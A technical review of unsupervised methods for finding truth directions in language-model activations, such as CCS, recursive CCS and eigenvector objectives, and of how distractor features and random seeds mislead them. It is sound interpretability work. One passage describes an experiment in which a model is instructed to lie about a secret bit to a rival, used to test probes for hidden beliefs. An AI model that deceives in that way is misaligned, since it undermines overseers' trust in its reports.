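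Real datasets have prominent features even when nobody adds a word like "Banana". Canavan and colleagues used political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning, and a prompt that specified which of the two to judge. With Llama 3.1 8B, most methods did well when the prompt specified political leaning and badly when it specified accuracy, because they tended to detect political leaning in both cases.

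### The exclusive-or objection

The Banana experiment seems contradictory, because training should never settle on a probe that simply detects "Banana". Such a probe would output 1 for both texts of a Banana pair and 0 for both texts of a Shed pair. The outputs would sum to 2 or 0, so the consistency loss would be 1 on every pair.

Theorem 1 describes a different probe, which outputs 1 for texts ending in "positive. Banana" or "negative. Shed", and 0 for texts ending in "negative. Banana" or "positive. Shed", so it responds to a combination of the two words (an exclusive or). Its outputs are 1 and 0 for a Banana pair and 0 and 1 for a Shed pair, so they always sum to one. Averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ then gives 1 for Banana and 0 for Shed.

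Let a be +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The combination is the product a·w. Half of the "positive" texts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", so the product averages zero among them, and the same is true of the "negative" texts. Normalisation therefore removes a but leaves a·w. No weighted sum of a and w, with or without a constant, equals a·w in all four cases, so a linear probe can use the product only if the language model's activations have a direction for it.

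The feature that CCS is meant to find has the same form as this useless one, so it is less odd than it may seem that a language model would compute it. If s is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, the final answer is correct exactly when a·s is +1. A model that can do the task has to combine the answer with the review, and it may combine the answer with other things too. Laurito and colleagues explain the Banana result this way, citing evidence that models have separate directions for the exclusive or of any two features.

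If all these combinations were as prominent as the features they are made of, ordinary probes would generalise very badly. For example, when a supervised truth probe is trained only on statements about geography, "true" always coincides with "true and about geography, or false and about something else". The probe would rely equally on both directions, which would cancel out on statements about chemistry. Since truth probes often do transfer to new topics, the combinations are presumably less prominent than the plain features.

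A toy model in Newgas's *Compressed Computation* (2025) suggests one reason. The model is a small network trained to compute the "and" of every pair among 100 inputs. For any two inputs, its neurons fell into four classes by response, and a weighted sum of the four classes can reproduce any truth table, including the exclusive or, which the network was not trained to compute. The exclusive or needs larger weights, however. Using Newgas's simplified table of neuron outputs, we calculate that one of the inputs can be recovered with weights of 4, 2.67, −4 and −2.67, while the exclusive or needs 0, 6.67, 6.67 and −13.33, a weight vector 2.4 times as long. Limiting a probe's weights therefore favors the plain input over the exclusive or if both fit the data.

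That preference does not protect CCS, because normalisation has already removed the plain feature a, and the consistency loss penalises plain features such as w, which are the same in both texts of a pair. This leaves combinations such as a·s and a·w, and in Chinchilla CCS often learned a·w, the combination with the random word.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues use the same analysis to remove distractors before training. They first average the two activation vectors in each pair, which cancels everything that changes sign between the two texts, including a, a·w and a·s, but keeps w. They then cluster the averages, ideally into a Banana cluster and a Shed cluster, and normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster. In the Banana cluster w is always +1, so a·w is the same as a, and subtracting the cluster's "Yes" and "No" averages removes it.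 The sentiment combination a·s survives because the cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

On Mistral-7B, with random words added to film reviews, this raised the average accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of the PCA method from 51% to 81%. A supervised probe, which is trained on labels, reached 94%. When the distractor was a character's stated opinion, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but the PCA method only from 68% to 69%.

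The method has to find clusters that correspond to the distractor and are not determined by the truth. Each cluster, like the dataset as a whole, must also include questions with both answers, because the projected displacements sum to zero within each cluster. Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters of as few as five pairs. With balanced labels, five randomly chosen questions have a 1 in 16 chance of all having the same answer, and in such a cluster normalisation would erase the truth along with the distractor.

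By design, the derivation by Laurito and colleagues also leaves in place any direction for the exclusive or of truth and the distractor, which here is a·s·w. This direction agrees with the truth in the Banana cluster and contradicts it in the Shed cluster, so a probe that followed it would classify half of the reviews correctly. The method also does not help when a change of template alters which knowledge the model uses, and Laurito and colleagues say that it cannot separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

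### Adding more laws of probability

Another response is to require more than consistency under negation. Laws for "and" and "or" eliminate many classifiers. For example, consistency under negation allows all 16 ways of labelling the four statements A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" true or false. Adding the other two laws leaves only 4, because the labels of A and B then determine the rest. Including more compounds of A and B does not reduce the number further. In general, m logically independent statements have 2^m consistent labellings, each of which describes a possible world.

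Credences leave even more room. Give each possible world a weight, so that the weights sum to one, and let the credence in a statement be the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. Credences built in this way obey every law of probability, whatever the weights. Here are two examples:

| | Weight: both true | Only A true | Only B true | Neither true | Credence in A | In B | In "A and B" | In "A or B" |
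|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second set | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The two sets differ on both A and B, but each satisfies every law of probability, so a training loss that enforced those laws perfectly would penalize neither.

Representing many coherent sets of beliefs can help a language model predict text, because the people who wrote its training text disagree. Burns had suggested that the truth-like features in a model might be few enough to list and check individually. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because they expect features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people to all help a model predict text from the internet, but they have not counted such features. Even when their probes followed a character's stated opinion, the probes may only have detected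 whether the opinion matched the final word.

The algorithm in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* adds a different requirement. It searches for logically consistent labels that the language model can also predict from one another. This requirement distinguishes between coherent labellings, but it favours concepts that are already prominent in the model. To demonstrate this limit, the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the word "sun". Using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the algorithm did no better than random guessing at finding these poems.

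### Coherent probabilities for dice

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, built the law of negation into a model of the activations. They trained a neural network to compress each activation vector into ten numbers and then rebuild the vector from them. If the vector came from a question about rolling a 5, reversing the sign of the first number, z₁, while keeping the other nine the same had to produce the vector for rolling anything other than a 5. The researchers then treated z₁ as log odds and converted it to a probability with a sigmoid.

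This is stricter than the CCS loss because z₁ has to help explain how the activations for an event differ from those for its complement, so two outputs that sum to one are not enough. Zhu and colleagues trained the network on 1,728 questions about dice and their complements, using Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on 480 new ones. The probabilities of dice rolls are known, so they could assess the network's probabilities as well as its yes/no answers.

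On the test questions, the sum of the probabilities that Gemma wrote for an event and its complement differed from one by 0.137 on average. For the recovered probabilities, the average difference was 0.038 with the sign-reversal step and 0.346 without it. Accuracy did not improve. The written and recovered probabilities both had a correlation of 0.73 with the true probabilities, and the difference between their mean squared errors (0.093 for written, 0.101 for recovered) was not statistically significant. Dividing each pair of written probabilities by their sum reduced the incoherence further, to 0.002, without looking inside the model. Zhu and colleagues point out that credences of 0.1 in heads and 0.9 in tails are coherent but wrong for a fair coin.

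The recovered probabilities correlated more strongly with those Gemma wrote (0.90) than with the true values. That is some evidence of a link to the model's own judgements, which coherence alone would not provide. But the constraint still doesn't determine the sign of z₁. Reversing z₁ everywhere in the network leaves the training objective unchanged, because the assumed distribution of z₁ is symmetric around zero. The scale depends on the fixed width of that distribution and on a conversion setting the researchers chose. They left constraints on conjunctions to future work.

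### Checking a probe on opposite statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* evaluates CCS probes with additional consistency requirements but does not change how they are trained. The researchers paired harmful statements with safe ones, by adding or removing "not" in some cases and by rewording in others. They made two versions of each statement, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", which gave four texts per pair, and tested 16 language models.

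One of their two measures, the contradiction index, adds the product of the probe's outputs for the two "Yes" texts to the product for the two "No" texts. It is zero if the probe fully accepts one statement and fully rejects the other, and 0.5 if every output is 0.5. The other measure, polar consistency, compares how strongly the probe accepts one statement with how strongly it rejects the opposite one. It is close to zero when these match and negative when the probe's outputs favor contradictory answers.

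As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, the contradiction index differed by 0.322 on average between the data with "not" and the control, and polar consistency differed by 0.274. The differences between the negated and the reworded statements were only 0.073 and 0.030. The measures therefore seem to respond much more to the meaning of "not" than to the choice of wording. This analysis included only cases in which the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 62.5% accuracy, and measuring that accuracy requires labels.

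Among the larger models, results with a separation accuracy of at least 75% had a median polar consistency of 0.055 and a median contradiction index of 0.410. If the outputs are exact complements, an index of 0.410 corresponds to a credence of about 0.71 in one statement and 0.29 in its opposite. These credences are coherent but not very confident, and the index does not show which statement has the higher one. In the researchers' illustrations, a probe that gives higher credence to the safe statement has an index of 0.17, and one that gives higher credence to the harmful statement has an index of 0.20, with polar consistency near zero for both. A probe that tracked whether a text endorses something harmful, regardless of whether the text is true, could also pass both tests.

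## Many directions that give nearly the same answers

In the Banana experiment, CCS sometimes produced useless answers that anyone with a few labels could have rejected. Labels are less help in choosing between probes that are all accurate. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger found twenty mutually orthogonal probes on the same activations with similar accuracy. How much the choice among them matters depends on whether they answer the same questions correctly.

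### Recursive CCS

Roger credits the idea to Nora Belrose. The first round is ordinary CCS, which finds a weight vector θ₁. The second round may use only vectors perpendicular to θ₁, the third only vectors perpendicular to both θ₁ and θ₂, and so on. This is the same as removing the component along each direction already found from every activation, then running CCS on what remains.

Roger ran 20 rounds of this recursive CCS on GPT-J and on the encoder of UnifiedQA, using last-layer activations, 10 random seeds and the same datasets as for his untrained probes. When he trained each probe on all the datasets together, accuracy on UnifiedQA was 92% in the first round and 91% in the second, and fell only slightly in later rounds. These accuracies are well above those of the untrained probes, so using labels to choose the sign doesn't explain them. The constraint also restricts the later probes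 very little, since 20 rounds use up only 2% of the 1,024 dimensions of UnifiedQA's activations.

If a model had as few truth-like features as Burns hoped, a few extra bits of information would identify its beliefs. Picking one probe out of twenty takes about 4.3 bits. Roger estimates that at least 20 bits are needed, because a sum of good probes is often a good probe too, once its length and constant are readjusted. If each of the twenty probes can be included in the sum or left out, there are 2^20 (about a million) candidates, and picking one takes 20 bits.

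The exact figure is partly a matter of convention, since Roger stopped after twenty rounds and weights other than 0 and 1 would give more candidates. He also left his experiments on sums out of the post because he had run them with older code. More importantly, these bits are for selecting a direction, which may take more bits than choosing between the candidates' answers. If the million candidates answer every question alike, choosing between their answers takes no bits. If they don't, a labelled question supplies up to one bit when the candidates split evenly on it and none when they all agree.

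### One direction that removes everything

In the comments on his post, Roger gave a toy case where perpendicular probes always agree, as in the earlier example with two equal entries. Activations have n entries, with every true statement at (1, 1, ..., 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, ..., −1). Every coordinate axis classifies perfectly, so recursive CCS could run for n rounds at 100% accuracy. But projecting out the single direction (1, 1, ..., 1) moves every point to the origin, and no probe can then tell true from false.

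He found a similar contrast in real activations. He averaged the normalised activations of the true texts, did the same for the false texts, and projected the difference between the two averages out of every activation. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Projecting out the direction that CCS had found lowered accuracy by one point on UnifiedQA.

Alex Mennen explained in the comments why one deletion can have a much larger effect than the other. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of entries varies together. For any two weight vectors v and w, wᵀΣv is the covariance between the scores w·x and v·x. Suppose v recovers the truth label exactly, so that v·x + c equals the label for every text. We then project out the direction Σv. Any probe on the remaining data has the same scores as one whose weight vector w is perpendicular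 to Σv. This means wᵀΣv = 0, so the probe's scores are uncorrelated with those of v, and therefore with the truth.

Recursive CCS deletes v, so the next probe w must satisfy w·v = 0. This doesn't limit wᵀΣv, the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the scores of w can still follow those of v closely. In the toy case with equally many true and false statements, every entry of Σ is 1, so Σv is (1, 1, ..., 1) whichever axis v is. Deleting the single direction Σv therefore disables all n perpendicular probes.

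Roger's difference of means is this same direction. When v·x + c equals a label of 1 for true and 0 for false, Σv is the covariance between the activations and the label. That covariance equals q(1 − q) times the difference between the class means, where q is the share of true texts.

No probe recovers real labels exactly, but deleting the mean difference always gives every linear score the same average over true texts as over false ones. This usually makes a linear classifier fail, but Roger pointed out that it doesn't have to, because outliers can distort an average. For example, if every false text scores 0, 90% of true texts score −1, and the other 10% score 9, both averages are 0, but a threshold at −0.5 still classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly. This can't happen when activations are normally distributed, because uncorrelated scores are then independent.

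So the drop to 50% shows little more than that the activations are reasonably well behaved. Another commenter produced the same drop with artificial three-dimensional data in which two dimensions predicted the label, and suggested that the result was a fact about linear algebra rather than about language models. Roger agreed that the result wasn't specific to neural networks.

### The dispute over functional equivalence

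In a comment on the post, Burns welcomed the experiments and said the original paper had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction. He cared about how many functionally different truth-like features there were. If the twenty probes sorted statements into true and false in roughly the same way, they were equivalent for his purposes. His best guess was that the activations formed two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, so many different planes could separate them. He didn't think the experiment gave much evidence for Roger's conclusion that narrowing the candidates down to the model's beliefs might be hard.

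The guess had some support, because Burns and colleagues had found accurate classifiers just by searching for directions along which the displacement vectors formed two clusters. But these have to be clusters of displacements, not of single activations. When Fry and colleagues plotted the single activations of a T5 model on BoolQ, the points where CCS outputs 0.5 did not cleanly separate true texts from false ones.

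Two clusters can easily produce Roger's result, but they don't guarantee that the probes agree. Suppose the displacements form two round clusters whose centres lie six standard deviations either side of the origin. Twenty mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 1/√20, or about 0.22, with the line joining the centres. Along each direction, the centres are only 1.34 standard deviations from the origin, which gives an accuracy of 91%. Because the noise in a round cluster is independent along perpendicular directions, any two of these probes would disagree on 16% of questions, and all twenty would be right on only 15%. If the centres were twice as far out, each probe would be right 99.6% of the time and any two would agree on more than 99% of questions.

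The round clusters are also a poor model of the real data because a probe along the line between their centres would make about one mistake in a billion. If a supervised probe's accuracy on the real data is well below 100%, and the probe hasn't simply overfitted, no such near-perfect direction exists. The twenty probes must then share many of their mistakes, because averaging probes with independent mistakes would produce a near-perfect direction. One commenter proposed averaging the twenty. Roger expected little gain, since an average of linear scores is itself a linear score and supervised training should already have found it. Someone else replied that averaging often helps on test data, but nobody reported trying it.

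This favours Burns on the datasets Roger used. Burns also drew support from the mean-difference experiment. He took it to suggest that there was functionally just one truth-like feature, but this does not follow, because two functionally different features can produce the same result. Suppose activations have two entries, each of which is 1 or −1 and matches the truth on 90% of questions, with independent mistakes. Two probes that each read a different entry disagree on 18% of questions, so they are not equivalent. The difference of class means points along (1, 1). Deleting that direction leaves only the difference between the two entries, which has the same distribution for true and false statements, so every probe falls to 50% accuracy.

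Burns's next suggestion was better: split the texts into two groups by CCS's answers, and use the difference between the groups' means as a new direction. Two probes that give identical answers on the same texts produce the same groups, and so the same new direction, even if their weight vectors point in different directions. Applying this method to all twenty probes would show how much of the difference between their directions comes from differences in their answers. It would also help with experiments that delete a feature from the model, for which Burns agreed that ordinary CCS is poorly suited.

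### Agreement question by question

The direct test of whether probes are functionally equivalent is to run them on the same questions and count how often their answers match. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee a close match, since two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% can agree on anywhere from 83% to 99% of questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 84%, close to the minimum, so agreement in the mid-eighties would be evidence against functional equivalence even though it sounds high.

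Nobody appears to have published this count for the orthogonal CCS probes. Farquhar and colleagues measured agreement between CCS and PCA, averaging over ten CCS seeds. The two methods always agreed more than independent methods with the same accuracies would. But CCS and PCA both tend to find high-variance directions, and they did not require the two methods' directions to differ.

Using DeBERTa on film reviews, Fry and colleagues found that the CCS and PCA directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.06. CCS classified 95.5% of the test reviews correctly and PCA 95%, so the two must have agreed on at least 90.5% of the reviews, even if they never made the same mistake.

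A better comparison of directions takes account of how the activations vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ordinary dot product of two weight vectors with wᵀΣv and rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1, which gives the correlation between the two probes' scores. In the toy case, two coordinate axes have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a correlation of 1. With supervised truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset ranked examples from another, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. If Roger had required uncorrelated scores as well as perpendicular vectors, each new probe would have had to capture something the earlier ones did not.

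Principal components meet both conditions. They are perpendicular, and their scores are uncorrelated on the data used to compute them. Schouten and Bloem classified with the leading components of the displacement vectors in Llama-2-7b, using the activations at the answer token:

| Dataset | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 47% | 51% |
| IMDB film reviews | 87% | 58% | 51% |
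| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 77% | 59% | 77% |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 54% | 71% | 52% |

On the two review datasets, only the first component does well, which fits Burns's view that the many good directions are versions of one feature. On SNLI, the first and third components are equally accurate, but their scores are uncorrelated, so they can't be near-copies of each other.

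In COPA, the more plausible answer often differs from the other in sentiment too. When Schouten and Bloem applied their eigenvector method, the first direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, while the second predicted the right answer 70% of the time. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which measures how much more the displacements vary along it than the activations do. One eigenvalue far above the rest suggests that the contrast pairs isolate a single feature, whereas two stood out on COPA. Reading the eigenvalues requires no labels, but a single large one could still reflect sentiment rather than correctness.

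### Probes that agree until the data change

Two probes that agree perfectly on ordinary test questions may still disagree on other questions. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit, with instructions to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A supervised probe fitted only on ally conversations can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two are always the same in those conversations. Two such probes, fitted under different wordings of the instructions, were both 100% accurate on new ally conversations. On the same rival conversations, one scored an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and the other 0.080, so they ranked most of these conversations in opposite orders. Their results on ally conversations gave no sign of this disagreement.

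CCS probes can split in this way too. In the Alice experiment on Chinchilla, Farquhar and colleagues found that almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice's wrong answers about companies, while the rest gave the correct topic. CCS did well on other topics, so the two groups would have looked functionally equivalent on a test set without companies. The experiment used a specially written prompt, so it doesn't show that Roger's twenty probes would split on ordinary questions.

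Ying and colleagues found both general and domain-specific directions in one model. They trained a probe on labelled data from all their domains of truth and lying together, deleted its direction, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another and accurate across all domains. After deleting the shared directions, they found others that were accurate in one domain and close to chance elsewhere. A list of perpendicular probes with similar accuracy on one dataset could therefore contain many versions of a general feature, several domain-specific features, or a mixture.

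A probe can also classify well by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained ordinary probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, on the activations of an image classifier. For each object, they then trained a second probe to detect images that the ordinary probe had wrongly flagged as containing it. The second probe was trained without any examples of the object, yet it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for chance. The two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, so the ordinary probes had apparently learned much of the same background. Synthetic images that strongly activated the ordinary horse probes included grass and hay. Images of horses indoors would test such a probe better than more images of horses in fields.

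Researchers can find cases that separate the probes, like the indoor horse, without truth labels, because they can measure how often probes agree on any set of questions, including ones that nobody can answer. If Roger's twenty probes gave the same answers across new topics, misleading prompts and characters with false beliefs, choosing between them would matter little for classification. Where the probes disagree, at least one must be wrong about the truth, so those are the questions worth labelling. Jayabahu similarly concludes that showing what a probe measures requires cases where the candidate targets would give different answers. Jayabahu's remedy was to add rival conversations with known answers to the training data, but someone looking for beliefs that a model hides may have no such examples.

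## Dependence on the random seed

Roger obtained different probes by forbidding each new one to reuse an earlier direction. Ordinary CCS has no such rule, but its runs can still produce different probes because the random seed sets each run's starting weights. The seed has no visible effect on some datasets, but on others one seed can give a probe that is right 90% of the time and another a probe that is no better than chance.

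### Why the starting weights matter

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This reaches the lowest loss from any starting point if the loss is convex, meaning that halfway between any two settings of the weights, the loss is never higher than the average of its values at those settings. Logistic regression, the usual supervised probe, has a convex loss, but the CCS loss is not convex. A probe (θ, b) and its mirror image (−θ, −b) have the same symmetrised loss. Halfway between them is the probe whose weights are all zero, which outputs 0.5 for every text and has a loss of 0.25. If a probe has a loss below 0.25, the loss at this halfway point is therefore higher than at the probe or its mirror image.

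That hump alone would do little harm, since runs that end on either side of it differ only in sign. A second feature that reverses within each pair causes more trouble. Suppose each "Yes" activation has two entries. One is +1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The other is +1 or −1 depending on a distractor unrelated to the answer. The "No" activation has the same entries with their signs reversed. A probe with weights (t₁, t₂) and b = 0 is then perfectly consistent, and its loss is

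½σ(−|t₁ + t₂|)² + ½σ(−|t₁ − t₂|)².

A probe with weights (3, 0) tracks the truth, and one with weights (0, 3) tracks the distractor. Both have a loss of 0.002. A probe with equal weights has a loss of at least 0.125, however large the weights are, because the two entries cancel on half of the questions and the outputs there are 0.5. With small steps, a run ends at the truth or the distractor, depending on which had more weight at the start, because reaching the other would mean crossing this ridge in the loss.

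When the truth and distractor entries are equally large, half of all random starts lie on each side of the ridge. If the truth entries are k times as large as the distractor entries, the share of starts that lead to the truth is (2/π)·arctan(k), which is 70% for k = 2 and 94% for k = 10. A good share of runs can therefore settle on a clearly weaker feature.

### Keeping the run with the lowest loss

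Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten, which discards runs that got stuck at a high loss. This selects an accurate probe only if accurate probes also have the lowest loss, which the training does not guarantee.

In the toy case, the assumption holds when the truth is the stronger feature. If the distractor entries are twice as large, a single run finds the truth 30% of the time, but probes that track the distractor reach a lower loss. The ten-run procedure therefore almost always returns a distractor probe, almost regardless of the seed. It returns the truth only when all ten runs find it, which happens about once in 200,000 attempts.

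Choosing among seeds is safer with labels, because the validation loss then measures how well the probe does the task, whereas the CCS loss measures only coherence and confidence. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained each of its labelled probes with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest loss on a validation set. This lowered the loss on test data by 0.008 on average compared with the median seed. Choosing a better type of probe lowered the loss much more, from 0.064 to 0.025.

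Burns and colleagues also used the loss to choose between the encoder and the decoder of T5 and UnifiedQA, and picked the encoder for both. But on the smaller UnifiedQA model that Fry and colleagues tested, CCS was 14 points more accurate on the decoder than on the encoder.

### How much accuracy varies

Schouten and Bloem trained CCS with 30 seeds on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. The table gives accuracies in per cent for seven of the datasets, with activations from the answer token. In RTE, as in SNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

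| Dataset | Mean ± standard deviation | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 86 | 87 | 88 |
| Entailment bank | 79 ± 10 | 84 | 86 | 87 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 49 | 86 | 90 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 51 | 55 | 68 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 46 | 50 | 61 |

The means and ranges cannot all describe the same runs, since the mean for the entailment bank is below its lowest accuracy. The results still show a clear broad pattern in which the seed has little effect on simple factual statements and reviews but can have a large effect on the harder inference tasks. The widest range, from 48% to 94% accuracy, came from the entailment bank when Schouten and Bloem used the full stop after the answer instead of the answer itself.

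On SNLI the median accuracy is 86%, far above the mean of 71%. If both figures come from the same runs, the better half of the probes scored at least 86% and the other half averaged at most about 56%, so hardly any probe would have scored near the mean. A standard deviation does not reveal such a split, so it is worth plotting the accuracy of every seed.

Farquhar and colleagues did this in their experiment with Alice, the character who deliberately misclassifies companies. The prompt for Chinchilla began with three worked examples. Alice classified an album correctly, then called an audio company an animal and a drinks company an album. The prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the word "company". It then gave a new text, two possible topics, and one of those topics as Alice's answer.

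Almost half of the 50 CCS probes followed Alice's answers about companies, although the probes differed only in their starting weights. Alice was right about only half of the texts overall, so her answers resemble the distractor in the toy case, where we would expect two features of similar strength to split the probes almost evenly.

The spread between seeds disappeared when Farquhar and colleagues stated Alice's opinion explicitly in film-review prompts. The CCS probes' outputs then tracked her opinion instead of the review. Results therefore varied less across seeds when the wrong feature was dominant than when the wrong and right features were about equally prominent.

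PCA and k-means were less sensitive to Alice's implicit opinion and usually gave the correct topic for companies. But a plot showed that the activations could also be grouped by Alice's answers, so the success of these methods may have depended on which grouping was stronger. The result also varied by model. On T5, CCS was only about 60% accurate on the other topics and much better on companies, with or without the misleading examples. Farquhar and colleagues think CCS had mostly learned to tell companies from everything else. On the instruction-tuned version of T5, accuracy was high with both prompts.

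Farquhar and colleagues reported every seed to test how robust the method was, so their result doesn't show which kind of probe the procedure of Burns and colleagues would have chosen. If both kinds were equally likely, its ten runs would include both 99.8% of the time, and the choice would depend on which kind had the lower loss.

### How similar the directions are

Fry and colleagues compared CCS directions with those of 20 CCS probes. The average cosine similarity was 0.78, or an angle of about 39 degrees. It was between 0.84 and 0.88 for DeBERTa and both parts of UnifiedQA, but only 0.53, or 58 degrees, for GPT-Neo.

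Whether such numbers are high depends on the level expected by chance. The cosine similarity of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. This follows from rotating the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, which makes the similarity equal to the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d entries sum to one, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation is therefore 0.031 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. Fry and colleagues measured an average of 0.02 for random probes, close to this prediction.

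In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger ran CCS with ten seeds per dataset and concluded that it always finds roughly the same direction, at least on datasets where it is accurate. He described a cosine similarity of 0.4 as already quite big in 1,024 or 4,096 dimensions. It is far too large to be chance, at 13 or 26 standard deviations above zero, respectively. But two directions with that similarity are still 66 degrees apart, and only 16% of the squared length of one lies along the other. Using them to delete or amplify "the" truth direction in a model would therefore produce quite different interventions.

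The average similarity also may not show how the directions are arranged. If half of the probes shared one direction and the other half shared a direction at right angles to it, the average would be about 0.5, as it would if every pair were 60 degrees apart. The average for GPT-Neo is consistent with either arrangement.

Some of the difference between directions may be left over from the random start. At each step, plain gradient descent changes θ by a weighted sum of the training activations, so it never changes the part of θ that is perpendicular to all of them. With 600 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, the normalised activations span at most 1,198 dimensions, and about 71% of the squared length of a random starting vector lies outside them. Suppose two runs begin with unit vectors and learn exactly the same thing, and that the learned part also has length one. Their similarity would be only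 about 0.58, although their credences on the training pairs would be identical. The leftover parts could still produce different credences on new texts. (The optimiser that Burns and colleagues used rescales each weight separately, so for CCS this is only an approximation.)

High similarity does not show that the probes have found the truth either, as these results from Fry and colleagues illustrate:

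| Activations and dataset | Similarity between CCS directions | CCS accuracy | Supervised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA decoder, IMDB | 0.99 | 93% | 92% |
| UnifiedQA encoder, Amazon | 0.96 | 94% | 95% |
| UnifiedQA encoder, RTE | 0.97 | 52% | 71% |
| GPT-Neo, IMDB | 0.63 | 62% | 82% |
| GPT-Neo, Amazon | 0.30 | 60% | 88% |

On RTE, the encoder probes found almost the same direction with every seed, but that direction was nearly useless for the task. A researcher who had no labels and took agreement between seeds as a sign of success would have trusted this probe more than the accurate one for Amazon reviews.

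### What each part of the loss contributes

When Schouten and Bloem removed the confidence loss, the probes became less stable and less accurate. On the five datasets they used, the standard deviation of accuracy was zero after rounding for full CCS and between 6 and 14 points with the consistency loss alone.

A probe can be consistent without distinguishing the "Yes" text from the "No" text. If it gives them scores of 0.01 and 0.02, its outputs are 0.5025 and 0.505, and the consistency loss is only 0.00006, even though both scores fall on the same side of zero. Scores of 3 and −2 separate the texts clearly but have a consistency loss of 0.005, about 90 times as high. Any direction along which the activations hardly vary will look consistent. Language models have many such directions, so a probe trained with the consistency loss alone depends heavily on its random initialization.

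Schouten and Bloem checked this by measuring how much of θ lies in the space spanned by the activations' leading principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. On film reviews, almost none of θ lay in this space for probes trained only for consistency, and adding the confidence loss increased the amount. Probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component.

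The confidence loss rules out many meaningless directions, which is why full CCS is much more stable. But because the loss favours high-variance directions, it can also favour the wrong feature. Schouten and Bloem therefore argue that the goal should be relative consistency, meaning that the sum of the two scores in a pair should be small compared with the scores themselves.

### Replacing the search with an eigenproblem

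Both Fry and colleagues and Schouten and Bloem proposed objectives without the sigmoid. Let θ have unit length, and let u = θ·x⁺ and v = θ·x⁻ be the scores of the two texts in a pair. The difference u − v measures how far apart the probe puts the two texts, and the sum u + v measures how far they are from being exact opposites. Fry and colleagues' midpoint-displacement loss trades one against the other:

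(λ − 1)·mean (u − v)² + λ·mean (u + v)².

At λ = 0 the loss rewards only separation, and the best direction is the first principal component of the displacement vectors. At λ = 1 it rewards only consistency. Fry and colleagues found that the values of λ that best reproduced CCS were all 0.9 or higher. The resulting directions had an average similarity of 0.63 with CCS probes, compared with 0.17 for PCA. When they used labels to choose the most accurate λ, accuracy averaged 76%, compared with 71% for CCS.

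Fry and colleagues still trained these probes from ten random starts and kept the lowest loss, but their objective can be solved exactly. Schouten and Bloem did this for a closely related one, which asks how much more the displacements vary along θ than the activations do:

mean (u − v)² − mean (u² + v²) = −2·mean (uv).

The right-hand side is large when the two scores tend to have opposite signs and to be far from zero. Substituting θ·x⁺ for u and θ·x⁻ for v turns it into θᵀMθ, where

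M = −mean (x⁺x⁻ᵀ + x⁻x⁺ᵀ).

M is a symmetric table of numbers that depends only on the data. To maximise θᵀMθ while keeping θ at unit length, subtract μ(θᵀθ − 1) and set the derivative with respect to θ to zero. This gives 2Mθ − 2μθ = 0, or

Mθ = μθ.

The solutions are the eigenvectors of M, the vectors that M only scales or reverses. Multiplying both sides by θᵀ shows that the objective at each solution equals its eigenvalue μ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. A standard routine computes it, and the answer does not depend on a random seed. The midpoint-displacement loss at λ = ½ is the mean of 2uv, so minimising it is the same problem.

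In the toy case with a truth entry and a distractor entry, this objective has no ridge. Its value for any mixture of the two directions is a weighted average of their eigenvalues, so moving weight towards the stronger feature always improves it. If the distractor is even slightly stronger, the method returns the distractor every time, whereas almost half of CCS runs would find the truth.

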